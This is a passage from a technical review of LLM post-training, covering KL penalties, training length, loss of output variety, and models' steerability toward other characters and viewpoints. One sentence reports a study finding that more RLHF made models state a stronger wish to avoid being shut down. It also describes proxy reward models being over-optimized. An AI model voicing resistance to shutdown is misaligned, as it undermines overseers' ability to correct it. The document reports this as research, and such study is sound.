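which starts at the same speed as the unpenalized run and levels off at the optimum. The table uses the earlier case in which the captain starts at 99% and the assistant's replies earn 0.4 more.

| Units of training | Captain's share with no penalty | Captain's share at β = 0.1 |
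|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 95% |
| 10 | 64% | 89% |
| 20 | 3% | 76% |
| 50 | about 0.00002% | 65% |

Early in training the two runs are hard to tell apart, because the model has not yet moved far enough for the penalty to matter. Later the penalized run levels off near 64%, while the other keeps moving until the captain character has disappeared. A researcher who compared the runs after 5 units might conclude that the penalty has no effect on characters, but after 50 units might conclude that it preserves them.

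Ordinary gradient ascent does not follow this rule. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a simple model with a separate adjustable score for each possible outcome. The gradient for each score is the outcome's current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Common outcomes therefore get larger updates than rare ones, even when their rewards are the same.

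Suppose the model answers a prompt as the assistant 40% of the time, as the captain 20% of the time, and with unusable text the other 40%. Replies as either character get a reward of 1, and unusable text gets 0. By the time training has reduced the unusable text to 1%, their equation gives the assistant 88% and the captain 11%, so the odds between them have gone from 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1. A completed run with the usual penalty at β = 0.24 would also reduce the unusable text to 1%, but it would keep the odds at 2 to 1, with 66% for the assistant and 33% for the captain. No choice of β reproduces the model that gradient ascent reached, because β never changes the odds between equally rewarded replies.

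Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence between outcomes as exponential and collapse as inevitable. The direction follows from their equation, but the speed seems overstated. As the leading outcome approaches certainty, the average reward approaches that outcome's reward, so the updates favoring it shrink toward zero. With only two outcomes, the odds eventually grow in proportion to training time, much slower than exponentially. A language model also has shared weights instead of a separate score for each reply. Their experiments still support the general point. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness.

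GX-Chen and colleagues found something similar in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model preferred before training, so the target can explain part of the result. But equal rewards should have preserved that preference, so the target cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, and something about the path must have reversed the preference in those runs.

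The order in which training uses different penalty weights can also matter. Dymetman gave the three-symbol model enough memory to represent the ideal distribution, but training directly at a small β still made it collapse. The early push toward correct answers was so strong that the model narrowed before it got near that distribution. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Two runs can therefore end with the same β and the same reward but differ in how much variety they retain.

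### The evidence for early stopping

The best-known evidence that the two settings are equivalent comes from the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the replies had really improved.

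The replies usually improved at first and then got worse. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for example, the reply the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than "A sponge" and the gold model scored much lower.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, a stronger penalty made a run settle at a shorter KL distance but did not change the gold score at any given distance. They concluded that the penalty's effect on true reward was similar to early stopping. They also warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO, the algorithm they used, already limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version, and this may have had some of the effect expected of an explicit penalty.

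Two other regularities fit the idealized rule. Without a penalty, the KL distance in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. After an early bend, the proxy rewards rose roughly with the square root of the KL distance, as Bai and colleagues had found. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with variance v, then t units of idealized training raise the average reward by t · v and move the model by t² · v/2 nats. Doubling the training time therefore doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the distance. Real rewards may not be normally distributed, so this only partly explains why the square-root pattern lasted so long.

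The reward gained by switching between two characters with fixed rewards does not keep growing with the square root of KL distance. After at most ln(1/p) nats, where p is the initial probability of the higher-reward character, the model always plays that character and switching can't raise the reward further. Any further KL distance has to come from changes in what that character says. A long run could therefore complete the change of speaker early, with most of its KL distance coming from changes in style and content.

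In Gao and colleagues' experiments, early stopping was equivalent to a KL penalty only in gold score. At the same KL distance, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized ones. This is expected in theory, because the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its distance. So even when gold score and KL distance matched, the penalized models had more of whatever the proxy overrated. If a reward model overrates the assistant's manners, a penalized run could have more of them than an unpenalized run at the same distance. Gao and colleagues did not examine the voice or character of the replies.

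### Training with little or no penalty

Much of post-training has since shifted to tasks with checkable answers, where developers often want the model to move far from its starting point. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *ARMOR* notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with β = 0.001. In 2025, some groups removed the penalty. Dymetman reports that they considered it unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning.

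*PrAg-PO* (2026) describes extended GRPO runs in which a KL penalty with a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. With β at zero, the objective no longer includes the reference model, so there is no penalty left to weaken. Only the number of steps, their size and the limits on individual updates then restrain training.

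Even a penalty in the code may not work as intended, because the program only estimates the divergence from sampled replies. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied two common estimators in *A Comedy of Estimators*. K1 is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for each token to the reference model's. K3 adds a correction that keeps every estimate at or above zero and usually makes it less noisy. Both give the right divergence on average, but training uses the gradient, which describes how the estimate changes as the weights change, and the gradient can still be wrong.

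Changing the weights affects the KL divergence by changing both the probability of each sampled reply and which replies the model samples. If the program subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT's training did, the algorithm accounts for the change in sampling. If the program adds the estimate to the loss, as GRPO does, automatic differentiation covers only the change in the probabilities. With the K1 estimator, that part of the gradient averages to zero.

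| Estimator and position | Gradient of the penalty | Training in the experiments of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the loss should thus behave like no penalty, whatever the value of β. Shah and colleagues tested this on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using four values of β between 0.05 and 1. Training became unstable at two of the four values in one model and three in the other. K3 in the loss does restrain the model, but its gradient at each token is that of the reversed divergence, and GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO's users may have been applying the reversed penalty by accident. If so, the last column of the first table describes their target better than the column before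 it. The correct combination, K1 in the reward, gave better results on both mathematics and unrelated science questions.

These results make it harder to compare β across papers. Two teams can use the same reward, β and reference model and still apply different penalties. If a team raises β and sees no effect, its penalty may be doing nothing.

### When the settings are interchangeable

Training for more steps can substitute for weakening the penalty while a run is still moving toward its target, provided that its updates reweight replies roughly in proportion to exp(reward). The two settings can then be compared by KL distance, and it is reasonable to group them under "optimization pressure", as Dierking and colleagues do. Once a penalized run has converged, further steps barely change the model, whereas lowering β gives it a new target to move toward.

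The equivalence also fails when characters earn equal rewards, since gradient ascent can widen the odds between them over time, while changing β cannot. It fails too when the network cannot represent its target, or when an abrupt start at a small β makes the network collapse before reaching it. In all these cases, a longer run can lose characters that would remain under the formula for the optimum.

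An experiment on the pull toward the assistant should therefore save checkpoints throughout each run and compare models at equal KL distance as well as at equal numbers of steps. It should also measure KL distance on persona prompts specifically. Suppose that 2% of the training prompts assign a character, and on those prompts the model switches from a character it almost always played to one it played 1% of the time. The switch adds at most 0.09 nats to the average over all prompts, which would be easy to miss in a run that moves several nats.

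## How much variety does post-training remove, and at which stage?

Post-training can remove well over half of the variety in a base model's replies. In Olmo 3, a family of open models with public checkpoints from every stage, nearly all of that loss came before the final stage of reinforcement learning, so the lack of a KL penalty in that stage cannot be the main cause. However, when researchers varied only the penalty's strength, β, smaller values generally left fewer distinct correct answers.

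### Text-davinci-002 and the first reports of mode collapse

In 2022, people compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model trained to follow instructions, with the company's older base model, davinci, and noticed that the newer model gave nearly the same answer each time. When asked "Are bugs real?", it replied that the question had no single answer, often with more than 99% probability on the next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability ranging from 10% to 70%.

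Observers called this mode collapse, a term from earlier work on image generators. Entropy is one way to measure it, and is high when probability is spread over many outcomes and zero when one outcome is certain. An even choice among 101 integers has an entropy of ln 101, or 4.6 nats. If one integer has a probability of 70% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.0 nats.

Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before the model picks each token, did not restore the variety text-davinci-002 had lost. At a temperature of 1.4, the model still gave its stock answer about bugs. At 1.9 its replies became nonsense, and other sensible answers never became common in between. If training had only made the model more confident in its existing preferences, a higher temperature would have easily brought those answers back.

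The same observers introduced the idea of attractors and tested it by editing the model's reply about bugs partway through, then letting the model continue. After one edit, which added a remark about people who mistake shadows for substance, the model still ended with the same sentence, word for word. Another edit broke the pattern, and the model concluded that bugs are probably real.

text-davinci-002 gave different stock answers to different questions. Reportedly, an OpenAI model that was trained too much for positive sentiment ended all its stories at a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

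OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. It did not use RLHF, although most people who discussed the model blamed RLHF for its mode collapse. OpenAI did use RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003, which did not settle on 97 when given the same prompt. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two trained models. Some researchers concluded that there was no strong reason to expect RLHF to cause more mode collapse than other fine-tuning.

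The correction was fair, but four prompts are too few to show that RLHF doesn't reduce variety. The entropy of a single number is also weak evidence about the variety of whole replies. A model could choose among as many words as usual at each step and still end every story at a wedding.

### Where variety falls in Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite a finding by Kirk and colleagues (2024) that RLHF reduces variety both among replies to one prompt and across replies to different prompts. To find where in post-training this loss occurs, they compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values.

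The checkpoints cover one base model and three lines of post-training. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each prompt, removed any reasoning text and measured variety in four ways. Their main measure, semantic variety, represents the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers and averages the distance between pairs. The Vendi score expresses similar information as an effective number of different replies, from 1 if all 16 mean the same thing to 16 if they have nothing in common. A third measure counts distinct sequences of words, and a fourth uses a classifier to check whether replies contradict each other.

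The table gives the average change in semantic variety at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Think lost almost all its variety at SFT. Its training data for that stage was about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it learned to imitate two rather similar styles.

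Instruct's SFT stage increased variety, despite the figure of −38. It started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, which had 38% of the base model's variety, and raised this to 62%. Supervised training can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. The recovery is plausibly due to the wider range of sources for the Instruct examples, but these examples also differed in other ways, such as having no reasoning text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of sources.

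DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of this difference to SFT, which had left Think with little variety to lose. It is therefore risky to call any one stage the cause of collapse, since a researcher would blame SFT after examining only Think but DPO after examining only the last two stages of Instruct. By the end, both lines had fallen from about 3.4 effective replies to about 1.8.

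The loss of variety can be hard to see in the wording. On a story-writing task, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model acting as judge also preferred individual Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a reader would notice the sameness only after reading several stories.

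Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered correctly 56% of the time and Think 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct replies alone. About 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and 57 to 64% on mathematics, but only 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. This method cannot separate useful variety from errors in story writing, which has no answer key.

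They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. When they made the Think models answer directly, accuracy fell on the harder tasks but variety generally did not return, so the loss was in the weights rather than the reply format.

### What a KL penalty could have saved

The reinforcement learning stage of Think and Instruct used no KL penalty, yet it changed average variety by 5 points or less. A penalty strong enough to prevent any change during this stage would have left Instruct with 39% of the base model's variety instead of 34%, and Think with 34% instead of 38%. It would therefore have preserved 5 of the 66 points that Instruct lost and prevented Think's 4-point recovery.

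DPO, by contrast, has a built-in penalty, because its loss function comes from the same penalized objective as RLHF and includes a β and a reference model. In Instruct, the stage with a penalty removed more than four times as much variety as the stage without one. This contradicts the simple claim that post-trained models lose variety because the KL penalty is missing, but it does not show that penalties cause collapse, since the two stages also differed in data and reward.

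Karouzos and colleagues suggest that changes such as removing KL penalties appear necessary to raise the final level of variety. Their evidence is thin because they did not compare reinforcement learning runs with and without a penalty. RL-Zero's 93% may also be high simply because those models improved less and so changed less. They solved only 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, which is no better than chance.

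The type of reward probably also matters. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, much of the reward came from checks on whether an answer was right. Such a check gives the same reward for a correct sum whether the model answers as a ship's captain or as an assistant. A reward model trained on human preferences also scores manner, including on prompts with no right answer. If it prefers one voice, training with a small β can amplify that preference. The Olmo 3 results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen in RLHF with a preference reward and no KL penalty.

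Verifiable rewards can still narrow replies on the tasks they cover. Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, but only 5% on average across all 15 tasks. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for working code kept 88% of the base model's variety, while the one rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99%.

### Experiments that vary β

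In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test, changing only the KL penalty. They used a very small language model that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. They first trained it on ten valid routes for each pair of start and end points in the training set, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise. To measure variety, they sampled 100 routes for each pair and counted the distinct valid ones.

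Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but ended up with a single route for each. Variety kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%, and accuracy on new pairs eventually fell too. With a penalty, the model kept many routes but never reached 100% training accuracy. A larger β preserved more variety but lowered accuracy.

All valid routes earn the same reward, so their relative probabilities drift during training, and the KL penalty pulls them back toward those of the reference model. Wang and colleagues point out that this helps only if the reference model is already reasonably good. The penalty keeps a rare valid route from disappearing, but it also prevents that route from becoming common.

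Their algorithm also reinforces every valid route, even when all the sampled routes are valid, which pushes the model to keep narrowing after it has learned the task. GRPO and its variants produce no reward signal when every reply in a group is correct, so models trained with them may narrow less after reaching perfect accuracy.

Those algorithms may not preserve variety while the model is still learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on problems with several correct answers, such as colouring a graph or choosing snack ingredients within nutritional limits. A program checks whether each reply is correct and identifies which solution it gives. The main measure of variety is the probability that two correct replies to the same problem give different solutions. This is 75% if the model spreads its correct replies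 evenly over four solutions, and zero if it always gives the same one.

Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five kinds of problem with three algorithms reduced the variety of its answers in 14 of the 15 cases. In the programming task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. The losses were larger in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, whose average variety fell by about 99% under two of the algorithms.

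d'Aliberti and colleagues then trained this smaller model with six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, and the initial model as the reference. On average over the three tasks where they could measure the initial model's variety, a larger β preserved more variety but made the model less likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

Results differed greatly between tasks. On the snack problems, two correct replies from the initial model gave different solutions 91% of the time. Training without a penalty reduced this to about zero. Training with β = 0.3 kept it at 93%, and the resulting model found a correct answer within eight attempts on 82.5% of the problems. On an algebra task, the same β gave only 10% variety and a 21% success rate. Another method, which had the model practise stored examples of different solutions, reached an 82% success rate on that task, but with only 4%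 variety. A strong penalty can preserve variety well when the reference model has plenty of it, but can lead to a low success rate when it doesn't.

The collapse at small β must come from how training proceeds or from what the network can represent. The optimum cannot account for it, because correct answers earn equal rewards.

Reinforcement learning without a penalty barely changed the average for Olmo 3, but that average includes many tasks that the reward did not directly target. By contrast, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of problem, which may explain why their results differ. The large loss on GSM8K suggests that narrowing is greatest on the tasks the reward targets. If so, training on mathematics with no penalty could leave role-play largely intact, while training on preferences about conversation would be more likely to affect it.

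Preference rewards have had less of this kind of testing. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) used a reward model trained on human preferences. In their method, the language model writes several replies to a question, such as 16, and is trained to imitate the one with the highest reward, with a KL penalty against the original model. They argue that maximizing reward without the penalty would put all the probability on one best reply, and report that collapse was a common problem in their experiments.

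To detect loss of variety, Mukobi and colleagues measured how similar the model's outputs were in wording, using the METEOR score. A KL penalty greatly reduced this similarity but also lowered the reward somewhat. This supports the idea that the penalty protects variety under a preference reward, but their β is not interchangeable with the one in ordinary RLHF because their penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

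### Why less variety need not mean a stronger persona

None of these experiments measured whether a model could still play a character. A model whose replies to a single prompt vary less is not necessarily more attached to the assistant persona, because its replies may still change when the prompt does. At a temperature of zero, for example, a model always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the same reply every time it receives the same prompt, but it can still play a captain when a prompt asks for one.

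Suppose half of a model's prompts are neutral and half tell it to be the captain, and it replies only as the captain or the assistant. The table gives the entropy of the voice, in nats, for three possible models.

| How the model replies | Entropy within each prompt | Entropy over all replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant on neutral prompts, captain when told | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Either voice at random on every prompt | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
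| Assistant on every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, mutual information, measures how much the instruction changes the voice. The model in the first row follows the instruction perfectly and has no variety within a prompt. The model in the second row ignores the instruction and has as much variety as two voices allow. If training turned the second model into the first, a measure of variety within prompts would show total collapse, even though the model had become fully steerable.

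Most of the measurements from Olmo 3 and the β experiments concern variety among responses to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues found that variety also fell across different prompts, which is closer to what matters for personas, since a model that answers everything as the assistant would score low on both measures. But ordinary prompts differ in topic as well as in the voice they call for, so a fall across prompts could also come from a narrower range of content or style.

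Replies to questions about values can be similar without expressing a single view. On one such task, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic variety at SFT, yet the classifier found more contradiction than agreement among the finished model's replies. It found more agreement than contradiction among Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was expressing several real positions or was inconsistent. They distinguish the statistical spread of replies from the range of perspectives in them, and say that measuring the range of perspectives requires separate tests.

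A model with a very narrow default can still respond to a change of prompt. Text-davinci-002 gave little variety when asked for a random number in the ordinary way. When the prompt imitated a Python session that printed a random integer, the model spread its probability much more evenly, and did so better than davinci.

In one test on poetry, a narrow default did go together with a failure to follow instructions. Sawicki and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who did not write in rhymed four-line stanzas, but most of the poems took that form. Even with 17 of Whitman's poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results departed from it. Without the same test on the base models, we can't tell how much of the failure came from post-training.

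## Does more optimization make other perspectives harder to call up?

Longer training on a one-sided signal makes a model worse at taking the other side when prompted to, even on topics the training didn't cover. The evidence about the KL penalty is less consistent. In multiple-choice tests, a weaker penalty makes a model lose this ability faster. But when models trained with RLHF answered in their own words, some of those with strong penalties ended up the least steerable. Both results come from Dierking and colleagues, whose experiments come close to the ideal of changing only the penalty strength β or the number of training steps.

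In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write many test questions, then gave them to models that differed in size and amount of RLHF. More RLHF made the models state stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration, and a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. These tests showed how a model's own stated views change with training, but didn't test whether the model could still argue for another view on request.

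### Training toward one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values described by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end, or pole, of a dimension. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which separates people who avoid uncertainty from people who tolerate it. Another asks whether to defend one's view against a team leader or defer to the leader's experience.

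For each dimension, the team trained one copy of a model toward one pole and another copy toward the opposite pole, for twelve runs per setting. Averaging across each pair cancels out any lean the model started with. Each run used only the 219 to 254 training questions for its own dimension. It made three passes through them, with the answers shown in both orders, which took about 1,300 to 1,500 updates. The team held out every question about work and family, plus a third of the questions on other topics, for testing.

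The experiments used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. The KL penalty weights, in the usual notation, were 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 for DPO, and eight values from 0.2 down to 0.001 for RLHF.

Besides neutral prompts, the team used steering prompts that told the model to always follow one pole. A question counted as steerable only if the model favoured the requested answer when steered toward each pole. A model that always picks the same answer therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

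The team also removed the answer options and had the models reply in a few sentences. Another language model rated the position in each reply from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is entirely on the side in question.

### The effect of longer training

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 on questions outside the training set. The last column is for a later repair, discussed below.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT toward one side | After the repair |
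|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side on neutral prompts | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions (steerability) | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Neutral prompt, own words: score for the trained side | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Steering prompts, own words: score for the requested side | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Most of the loss of steerability in the multiple-choice test came early. Steerability fell from 88% to 27% in the first 48 updates, less than a twentieth of the run. The results were almost the same on work and family, the two topics that no run had trained on. All twelve runs showed the pattern, including those that trained against the model's initial preference. In the five dimensions where Llama 3.1 initially had a clear preference, steerability fell faster when training opposed that preference.

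In the multiple-choice test, training on answers to plain questions had an almost total effect on how the model responded to an explicit instruction to adopt a viewpoint, even though none of the training prompts contained such an instruction. By the reasoning behind inoculation prompting, the effect should have been weak.

Steerability fell much less when the models answered in their own words. When told to argue for the side that training opposed, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before training, 4.89 after 1,314 updates and 5.12 at the end. On average it still took the requested side, though less firmly. At 1,314 updates, the same models followed both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers became less steerable only at the last two checkpoints of its SFT run.

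Training didn't weaken the effect of the steering instruction either. Before training, the instruction moved the average written answer 2.3 points from the neutral position toward the requested side. After training, an instruction to take the opposing side moved the answer 3.2 points, but the answer started much further away and didn't get as far toward that side as it had before. This fits the mixture calculation, in which training and the prompt both shift the odds and one has to outweigh the other. A stronger default can therefore reduce a model's steerability even if the model responds to instructions as much as before.

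### The effect of a weaker penalty

The clearest evidence that β matters comes from DPO. Default collapse was nearly complete at every setting, but after the same number of training examples, steerability was still above 80% at β = 2 and had fallen below 25% at β = 0.05. Two models can therefore give almost the same answers to neutral questions but differ greatly in how well they follow an instruction to disagree. A developer who tested only neutral questions would see no reason to choose the stronger penalty.

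Dierking and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of pole and penalty weight, so they could not measure variation between repeated runs. Averaging over twelve runs helps, and a difference of more than 55 points is unlikely to be noise. However, the DPO results cover only multiple-choice answers.

RLHF gave a more confusing picture. The table shows the final models, averaged over the twelve runs at each penalty weight.

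| β | Picks the trained side on neutral prompts | Probability on the two answer letters | Usable answers in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 41% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 20% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 36% | 91% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 29% | 87% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 41% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% | 67% |

The default changed roughly as the formula for the optimum predicts. The reward models scored the favoured answer higher by a median of 0.08 to 0.50 points, depending on the dimension and pole. A lead of 0.08 multiplies the odds of that answer by 55 at β = 0.02 but by only 2.2 at β = 0.1, which is too little to overturn a firm starting preference. When training rewarded competition and material success, the case with the 0.08 lead, the default reached the trained side only at β = 0.005 and 0.002. It fell short at 0.001 even though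 the penalty was weaker there, which shows how erratic single runs can be.

In the multiple-choice test, steerability declined during training at every β, and faster when the penalty was weaker. The written answers did not follow this pattern. After 48 updates, scores for following instructions were between 5.96 and 6.17 at all eight settings, close to the original 6.28. By the end of training they had fallen to between 4.3 and 5.5, and the scores at β = 0.1 and 0.05 (4.31 and 4.56) were lower than the score at β = 0.001 (5.38). Dierking and colleagues conclude that the loss in written answers follows the length of training rather than β.

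The unusually narrow penalty in these runs may be part of the explanation. Ordinary RLHF measures the KL distance over complete replies. These runs rescaled the probabilities of the two listed answers to sum to one, then calculated both the reward and the KL distance over those two alone. A model could therefore shift nearly all its probability to other text without increasing the penalty. Before training, Llama 3.1 put 91 to 95% of its next-token probability on the two answer letters. By the end of training at β = 0.1, it put only 13% there, and almost a third of its written answers were unusable. A normal penalty of the same strength would have resisted this change.

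The score of 4.31 also looks more like general damage to instruction-following than a pull toward one perspective. A model that ignores instructions averages 4, because its losses on one side are offset by its gains on the other. At strong penalties, the neutral answers had not moved far toward the trained side either (they scored 4.42 at β = 0.2).

At β = 0.001, neutral answers already scored 6.16 for the trained side. If answers instructed to take that side scored at least as high, those instructed to take the opposing side scored at most about 4.6, since the two scores average 5.38. The weakly penalized models may therefore have been poor at taking the opposing side too, which the average obscures.

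Written answers are the more relevant test for role-play, because a character has to speak. They support the claim that longer training reduces steerability, but not the claim that a weaker penalty does. An experiment with a penalty on complete replies could still find such an effect.

Disagreement in the preference data gave limited protection. Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions to simulate a quarter of the population holding the opposing view. At β = 0.001, the models still picked the majority's side on 93% of neutral questions, about the same as with unanimous data, because the reward model had learned the majority's view as a general rule and applied it nearly everywhere. With a 55/45 split, the models picked the majority's side on 70% of neutral questions, because the reward models barely distinguished the two answers.

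### "Can't" or "won't"?

A model that fails to take the opposing side might be unable to identify the answer that side calls for, or it might identify the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they showed the model a principle and two answers and asked which answer matched the principle, making clear that they were not asking for its own preference. They counted a question as recognized if the model matched the right answer to each of the two poles.

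Recognition and steerability mostly fell together. For Llama 3.1, recognition dropped from 76% to 11% during SFT, and recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed. Only a small share of steering failures were "won't" failures, where the model recognized the right answer but did not choose it when told to.

The models may still have been able to tell the answers apart. A model that had lost this knowledge and guessed would score about 25% on the recognition test. A score of 11% means that the model was systematically choosing the trained answer, even when asked only which answer fitted a description, which looks like a habit. The written answers also suggest that the models kept this knowledge, since a model that can still argue for the opposing side presumably has some representation of what that side holds.

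A model can also be steered on questions where it fails the recognition test. Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions and passed the test on 76%, so on at least 12% it followed the instructions without passing.

A smaller replication further weakens the evidence for this link. Its two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans on Pew Research Center survey questions. SFT toward one group reduced steerability on unseen political questions from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

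The table's last column shows a repair called recognition tuning. Dierking and colleagues took the final SFT versions of Llama 3.1 and trained them only on recognition questions for both poles, without any steering prompts. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates and ended at 95%, with recognition at 94%. The models still picked the trained side by default on 90% of neutral questions. This default stayed above 90% in ten of the twelve runs but fell to 74% in one and 35% in another. On the political survey questions, recognition tuning raised steerability to 66%, well above its level before any training, and left the default at 90%.

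The multiple-choice recovery is less surprising than it sounds, because a model told to pick the answer that fits a stated principle has to do little more than recognize which answer fits. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may be transfer between two similarly worded tasks. The recovery in written answers is better evidence, because recognition tuning never asked for prose, yet the score for following instructions rose to 6.63, higher than before any training. That score covers only the usable answers, which were 87% of the total on average but just 21% in one run.

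If SFT had erased the opposing perspective, a short course of matching exercises would hardly have brought back coherent arguments for it. The ability was probably still in the network, and training had made it harder to reach. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a strong default and good steerability in the same model, since the two moved separately here. (Stance-distribution matching, a change to the training objective that Dierking and colleagues also propose, acts on the default rather than on steerability.)

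### From a value to a character

One side of a value dimension is much simpler than a character. There are only two possible answers, so a model that fails to take the untrained side has to take the trained one, and every failure looks like a return to the trained side. A model that fails to play a captain might respond as the assistant, but it might also respond as a pirate or as nobody in particular. A score on a single dimension cannot distinguish these outcomes.

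The written test was somewhat closer to role-play. The model had to answer from a viewpoint "as though it were your own long-held view" without revealing that it had been given one. Llama 3.1 did this less well after training. But a model could pass by arguing the assigned position in an assistant's usual tone, so the test could completely miss the loss of a voice.

The training data was also one-sided by design, with every example rewarding the same pole and none rewarding the model for adapting to a prompt. Ordinary post-training includes many requests to write in a certain style, argue a given case or play a part, and it usually rewards compliance. This should help preserve steerability, so the speed of the loss in this experiment may be close to a worst case. But few ordinary post-training examples involve hierarchy or uncertainty, whereas nearly all of them can reward an assistant's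 manner, so the pressure toward that manner may be broader than any in this experiment.

Each test consisted of a single question with the instruction directly before it, so none of them measured reversion.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Comparisons between finished models cannot isolate the effect of β or the number of training steps, but they reflect a realistic mix of training. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. It defines in-context steerability as the ability to use new information in the prompt to override what the model would otherwise predict. Its tests steer models mainly with examples. In one test, the prompt contains some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, and the model must predict that person's next answer.

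The tests cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. The instruction-tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what such training optimizes. The decline was specific to steering. On general capability benchmarks, where prompts also included examples, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

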